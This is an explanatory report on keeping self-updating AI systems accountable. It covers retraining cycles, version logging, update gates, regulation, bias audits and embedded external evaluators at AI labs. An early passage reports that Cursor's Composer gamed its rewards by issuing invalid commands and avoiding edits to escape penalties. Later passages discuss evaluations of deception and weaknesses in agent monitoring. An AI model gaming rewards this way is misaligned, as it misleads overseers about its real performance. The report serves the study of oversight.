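The software company Cursor retrains much more often. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how it updates Composer, a model that writes and edits code. Cursor collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from user sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's parameters. It then tests the new version and releases it if the tests show no significant decline. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison of versions among users, the retrained model's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent. For Tab, which suggests code as people type, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step.

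Composer also learned to exploit its rewards. At first Cursor discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a bad score. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since code it had not written could not be penalised. Cursor noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward.

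Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than in a simulation, because people trying to get work done will not put up with them. This is plausible for code, where feedback arrives within an hour, but less so for credit, where a refused applicant usually goes elsewhere and the lender never learns that the refusal was a mistake.

| System | What changes after release | Is it online learning? |
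|---|---|---|
| Tay | Its conversational model, from users' replies | Possibly, but the mechanism is unclear |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | All parameters, in occasional updates | No, periodic retraining |
| Composer | All parameters, as often as every five hours | Not strictly, because each version stays fixed while people use it |
| Claude's memory | Stored notes | No, the parameters are frozen |

More companies may follow Cursor. Trajectory, a startup covered in WIRED's *Former Google and Apple Researchers Launch a Startup*, wants to help other businesses regularly train their AI products on what users do. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* predicts that continual parameter updates will catch on first in high-volume work with clear feedback. It says lack of trust is part of the obstacle, because companies need good answers on forgetting, poisoning,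 auditing and rollback before they let a model routinely update itself.

### Saving a model that keeps changing

The most direct remedy for the forensic problem is to save old versions of the system. A network with 330 million parameters, like Nubank's transformer, takes up about 1.3 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter. Saving a copy every night would take roughly 480 gigabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary disk. If the network learned after every decision and made a million decisions a year, saving every version would take about 1.3 million gigabytes a year.

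The lender could instead save one version a night and record the updates in between and the data behind them. In the one-weight example, Monday's weight, the other customer's record, her repayment and the step size are enough to recreate Tuesday's weight. For a real network, the lender would also need the exact order of the data and any random numbers used. Small rounding differences, which matter little in a single replay, can build up because each update starts from the result of the last. The lender would also have to keep personal data longer, and a customer may have a right to have hers deleted.

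For credit decisions, it seems much simpler to let the network learn only overnight. There are then 365 versions a year, and the lender needs to log only which one made each decision. This delays learning by a few hours, which hardly matters when the outcomes take six months to arrive.

### Testing each update, and watching between tests

Afdideh and colleagues built a gate for medical AI that examines a model after each retraining. It approves the new version, approves it with conditions, sends it to clinicians or rejects it. A separate alarm warns if the version already in use is at risk.

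The gate was tested on a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. After one retraining, the model caught 70.2 per cent of cases. The gate rejects any model below 65 per cent and sends any model below 66 per cent for review, so those fixed limits alone would have let this one through. The gate sent it for review because it was more than the permitted 1.5 points below the original model's 72.3 per cent.

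In another test, Afdideh and colleagues added 25,000 corrupted records. The share of sepsis cases caught fell from 82.4 to 42.8 per cent, and the gate rejected the model and raised the alarm. A common measure of overall ranking accuracy, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1, fell only from 0.919 to 0.912, so an inspector who relied on it would have missed the failure. SHAP gave a clearer signal, as the correlation between the model's ranking of its inputs and the original ranking fell from about 0.9 or higher to 0.59. A sudden change in explanations can therefore be a useful warning even if nobody trusts any single explanation. The researchers designed these faults to trigger particular decisions, so the tests confirm that the gate follows its rules but show little about how well it would handle unplanned faults.

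Testing every update separately also produces false alarms, as any long series of comparisons does. Sequential monitoring keeps them rare by adding up evidence over time. In the CUSUM method (short for cumulative sum), the lender keeps a running total:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + d(t) − 0.5)

Here d(t) is the number of points by which the day's measured gap exceeds the original 2. Subtracting 0.5 each day keeps ordinary noise from building up, and the lender investigates when the total passes 5. If the lender decides 5,000 applications from each group every day, each daily measurement has a standard error of about 1 point. A gap that widens by 0.1 points a day would typically set off the alarm around day 15, when the gap is about 3.5 points and still well below the limit. If the gap stayed at 2, false alarms would come about once every two and a half years. A small lender would take longer to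 detect the same widening because its daily figures are noisier.

### Going back, or not changing at all

Rollback limits the damage from a bad update if the old version still exists, but it does not reverse decisions made in the meantime. OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT-4o but could not take back the advice people had already received. A lender that withdraws an update would have to find everyone that version refused and reassess them. The old version may also fit current applicants less well than it once did.

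Freezing the model makes testing and forensic audits easiest, but a frozen model keeps its mistakes. The hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied needed a new prediction target, and a rule against changes would have preserved its bias. The world can also change after testing, so a frozen network that passed its tests in 2024 could be unfair in 2026.

By June 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,500 medical devices that use machine learning. Afdideh and colleagues report that manufacturers still generally lock these devices, which stops them learning after release. They add that the FDA's adverse-event database cannot capture a gradual decline in performance, because that is not a reportable event. China's rules are stricter. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, its regulator does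 not allow a medical device to keep learning in use and expects identical inputs to give identical results.

### Approving changes in advance

A US law of December 2022 lets a manufacturer have a plan for future changes approved along with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that the plan describe each change, the methods for making and testing it, and its benefits and risks. The August 2025 version keeps these three parts. A manufacturer that follows the plan does not have to apply again for each change.

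The 2024 version recommends testing each update against both the original device and the last modified one, which addresses the slowly growing gap. The plan should rule out releasing a change that fails its tests if the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure. The FDA will also consider updates that software makes automatically, though it suggests manufacturers set boundaries for them. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies* stresses that an approved plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning.

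The makers of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease, used such a plan for an update. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the same statistical targets as the original, and that no patient's data could appear in both training and testing. Most manufacturers have not used such a plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 devices the agency authorised in 2024 had one.

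The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to all high-risk systems. A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43(4) as adopted in 2024 (reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 43*), changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. The Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the provider must also have assessed the changes at that point.

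For credit scoring, this is much weaker than the American scheme for medical devices. The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before approving it, but Article 43 has the provider of a credit-scoring system assess its own system, without an outside body. A provider could write a broad plan and then find that its own updates comply.

It is also unclear how much change a plan can cover. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes a hypothetical company that periodically retrains its recruitment software on the last twelve months of applications. Accuracy may shift slightly between demographic groups. Whether that shift counts as substantial depends partly on what the first assessment anticipated. A lender that changes a purchased network beyond what the assessment covered may become its provider and take on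 a provider's duties.

CERRE also describes a hospital in which one system's risk score sets the alarm threshold of another. The first system's provider releases an update, declared in advance, that makes the score more accurate for elderly patients. The second system may now perform worse, although nobody has changed it, because it was built for the old scores. A lender with a fixed cut-off of 36 per cent could have the same problem after its scoring agency improves the model. Each provider could comply with its own plan without anyone testing how the systems work together.

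To limit feedback loops, Article 15(4) requires providers to design systems that continue to learn so as to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. For a lender, this could mean checking whether its refusals have cut off the data on some group. These duties, too, will apply to credit scoring only from December 2027. Medical devices in the EU must also meet separate rules, which contain no explicit provision for self-learning algorithms, according to *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR*. Manufacturers may respond by freezing their models.

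The Product Liability Directive gives providers a financial reason to control what their products learn. A court judging whether a product was defective must consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale. Suppose the insulin app gave sound advice when the woman with diabetes installed it, then learned a dangerous dose from later users. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market, but the directive removes that defence if the defect comes from software, including updates, that the manufacturer still controls. Under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The woman would still have to show that the app was defective on the day she was injured, and the best evidence would be a saved copy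 of that day's version.

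## Who inspects AI systems from outside, and does inspection work?

Suppose an auditor finds that the lender's network approves 50 per cent of applications from one group and 45 per cent from another, and that chance does not explain the gap. The lender could simply ignore her report. For the finding to have any effect, the auditor has to be independent of the lender, or she may never report the gap. She needs access to the decisions and the system behind them. There has to be a standard for judging whether a gap of 5 percentage points is too large. She has to be able to publish, so that applicants and courts learn of the gap. Finally, somebody must have the power to make the lender change its network or compensate people. Without that power, the lender faces none of the consequences that Bovens considers essential to accountability.

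An auditor's independence depends partly on who pays them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, an experiment on pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own auditors. For some factories, chosen at random, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of payment, but it is still better evidence than anyone has about audits of AI.

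### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) is one of the first laws to require audits of AI. Since July 2023, employers that screen people with an automated tool have needed an independent bias audit every year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it (Langley, *NYC Local Law 144*, 2026).

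The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

If a tool selects 30 per cent of men and 24 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 24/30 = 0.8. The law requires these figures for sex, race and ethnicity but not for age or disability, so an audit under it would not test Derek Mobley's age claim against Workday. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although a rejected candidate might use the figure in a discrimination lawsuit.

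*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the rules also leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, found problems with how reliable the data are and which groups the tests include. They work for an audit firm that built software for complying with the law, so they have a stake in auditing but little reason to exaggerate the flaws of these audits.

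Few employers have published an audit. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues report that 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls this discretion "unfettered". An employer whose recruiters make the final choice, for example, may conclude that it has nothing to publish.

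Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether the tools were really that even-handed or whether employers with worse results decided that the law did not apply to them.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city agency that enforces Local Law 144, New York City's AI hiring law. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the agency had found only one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". His announcement, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI, which is when applicants most need its help.

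A rough calculation shows how much this weakens the law. Fines are up to $500 for the first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and every day of unlawful use counts separately. Using an unaudited tool for 100 days could therefore cost

$500 + 99 × $1,500 = $149,000

If the agency notices only one violation in 17, the expected fine drops to about $8,800, and that assumes it looks at the company at all. An employer might reasonably prefer that risk to publishing a bad ratio. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, so the odds of being caught may change.

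### Self-assessment under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a provider puts a high-risk system on the market. For credit scoring and hiring, the provider carries out the assessment itself. It checks its quality management and technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and checks that it designed the system as documented. It then signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database.

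Among the uses the EU AI Act lists as high-risk, only biometric ones such as face recognition may need an outside assessor, called a notified body. Providers of these systems can avoid outside assessment by fully applying the EU's official technical standards. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the existing checks for those products, which often involve a notified body.

Self-assessment has some merit because the provider knows its system best and there may be too few qualified assessors for every hiring tool in Europe. But a provider that trained its network on the wrong target, as the makers of the hospital algorithm did, could document that choice perfectly and still approve it.

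Independent scrutiny comes later, from national authorities, which for a bank's credit model normally means the financial supervisor. The supervisor can demand the documentation and training data, and the source code if other checks are not enough. It can order the provider to fix or withdraw the system, and fines for breaching a provider's duties go up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. These powers are much stronger than New York's, but they also depend on the authority looking for violations. The duties begin in December 2027, so there will be no evidence until after then of how well this works for credit scoring.

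### What bank supervisors already do

In 2011, long before the current wave of AI, two US banking regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7. It asked banks to have their models validated by people who had not built them and had no stake in the result. Validators were to examine whether a model's design made sense, monitor it in use, and compare its predictions with what happened. Banks were to validate the models they bought in the same way, even if the provider kept the details secret.

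The guidance called this "effective challenge" and said it required competence, the right incentives, and enough influence to get a model changed. It is only partly an outside control, because judging a model's design requires some understanding of the model. A bank can compare a neural network's predictions with actual defaults without understanding how the network works, but it will find the network's design harder to justify than a points table's.

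The validators usually work for the bank. Government examiners then check whether the bank validates its models properly. They have a legal right to its records, and their agencies can order it to change its practices. However, the examiners keep their reports confidential, so a refused applicant would never see them. The guidance is also mainly about protecting the bank from losses, so a model that predicts defaults accurately but excludes too many people from one group could pass validation.

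Strong powers also don't help if nobody uses them in time. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as comparable banks. In a review published that April, the Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had seen problems but had not acted forcefully enough. The bank's failure had nothing to do with AI, but its supervisors had access, a standard and legal authority, which is more than most AI inspectors have.

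### Illinois and the largest AI developers

Illinois has gone further than other US states in regulating companies that build the most advanced AI models. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor checks compliance with the law and assesses the company's internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). According to a guide from the software distributor Carahsoft, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the company, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but private individuals cannot sue under the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts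 Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

On paper this arrangement meets all five conditions, but the standard is weak. Each developer writes its own framework for managing catastrophic risks, and much of the audit checks whether the developer follows it. A company that promises little can easily comply. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

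Some developers have given outside evaluators access without being legally required to. For years, evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a company may already be using the model internally, and much of the risk depends on how it monitors that use. Apollo, a safety lab that does such evaluations, says the problem behind the break-in at Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, and tests of a finished model could not have caught it.

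In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR office space, equipment and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. However, it can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what falls into them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, since some information would help rivals or malicious actors.

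The arrangement grew out of earlier reviews, which suggest that METR is willing to criticise. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but judged the evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had surveyed its staff and counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic still had the right to veto publication of a later review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it did not use that right and redacted nothing.

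The most important finding so far concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. In August 2026 the company publicly reported a speed-up, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR also saw the private version of that report. The private version gave a central estimate of just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and said "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

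The difference matters because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but judged that those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Someone reading only the public report could not have worked this out.

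METR also published its own estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR did not test the unreleased models itself.

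Readers have to take much of this estimate on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. When the chair of a UK parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, the company refused to supply the unredacted report. Its reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), accepts that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

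Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He also points out that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time.

The worry about independence is reasonable, but METR's published criticisms and its funding both weaken it. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the assessment but no other payment. Gyges makes a stronger case about authority. Anthropic compares its evaluators to resident bank examiners, but an examiner's agency can order a bank to change, while METR can only publish what Anthropic leaves unredacted.

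### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In mid-November the company signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and the research organisation Transluce. Their tasks are narrower than the promise suggested. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training on rewards). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

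Apollo's agreement is the easiest to compare with METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Limited to an agreed scope |
| Redactions | Within agreed categories, which Anthropic interprets | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
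| What the evaluators can say about redactions | That Anthropic made them, and whether they affected important findings | How they affect the conclusions |

Apollo can publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees only if the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. This restriction protects the company from rumours, but it also gives OpenAI a say over the evidence most likely to surprise it. OpenAI can also request a delay before publication, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out a procedure for disputes.

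In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complains that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

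None of these pilots had finished by early December 2026, so it is too soon to judge their findings. A smaller exercise shows that even brief access can be useful. METR's *Updates* reports that one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

### Do human reviewers catch the mistakes?

An audit examines a system, but the refused applicant might prefer to have a person look at her case. EU law often gives her that right when a decision is fully automated, and many other policies rely on human oversight. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies and concludes that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms.

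Some arithmetic shows why reviewing is hard. Suppose the network is right in a share a of cases. A reviewer corrects a share v of its mistakes but also wrongly overturns a share u of its correct decisions. Her review improves the results only if

(1 − a)v > au, or v/u > a/(1 − a)

If the network is right 90 per cent of the time, she improves on its accuracy only when she is more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a correct one. In the earlier experiment, the AI's advice was right in 75 per cent of trials, so the ratio had to be above 3. People who saw only the overall advice had a ratio of about 1.4, so they would have done better to follow it every time.

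Human reviewers also struggle to catch bias. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany on hiring and lending decisions and found that they were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory AI as from a fair one. *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, had 528 people choose among job candidates of different races. Without AI, participants selected each group about equally often. When an AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, in up to 90 per cent of cases.

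Human review works better when reviewers have information the model lacks. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a US child-welfare hotline where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff could compare the scores with the caller's account and the family's records. They were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it sometimes required a supervisor's approval. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found a similar pattern. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, but combining them tended to help when the people alone outperformed the AI.

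Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found in *To Trust or to Think* that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the design made them think first, for example by having them decide before they saw the AI's answer. But participants liked these designs least.

A loan officer who had the application form could therefore have noticed that the applicant listed one move and the network counted two. She would need a few minutes for each file and permission to overrule the score. An officer who sees only "40 per cent, refuse" has nothing to check it against. The lender can test whether its officers catch errors by mixing files with known errors in with real ones and measuring v and u. Green would go further and require an agency to show evidence that its oversight works before it may use the algorithm.

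### False assurance, small firms and secrets

An audit that misses a problem can do harm, because people may stop looking for it. A job applicant who reads that a tool passed an "independent bias audit" is unlikely to know that the audit ignored age and had no pass mark. Evaluators can reduce this danger by publishing the limits of their evaluations along with their findings. METR lists which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI. These disclosures help careful readers, but most applicants will see only the word "audited". A law that requires audits should therefore also set the standard a system must meet to pass.

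Another worry is cost, since an audit takes about as much work for a small lender as for a large one. The small lender may also not have the 1,560 cases per group needed to detect a gap of 5 points. Illinois avoids these problems by covering only large developers. New York lets employers rely in some circumstances on an audit that uses other employers' data, so many firms can share the cost of testing one tool. But a tool that treats people evenly across a hundred employers overall can still treat them unevenly at one of them. A small lender that cannot afford its own audit could at least keep records in a standard form, so that a regulator could combine them with other lenders' records.

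Companies also have reason to fear that inspections could expose their secrets. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key to publicly available models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. Having inspectors work on the company's premises and redacting the published report reduce the risk. But a company that chooses the redactions also controls how much anyone can check. The CJEU dealt with the same conflict in CK's case by having the company show its secrets to an authority or a court, which then decides what the other side may see. A regulator with the power to read METR's full report in confidence could likewise judge whether each redaction protects a real secret, without revealing anything to Anthropic's competitors.
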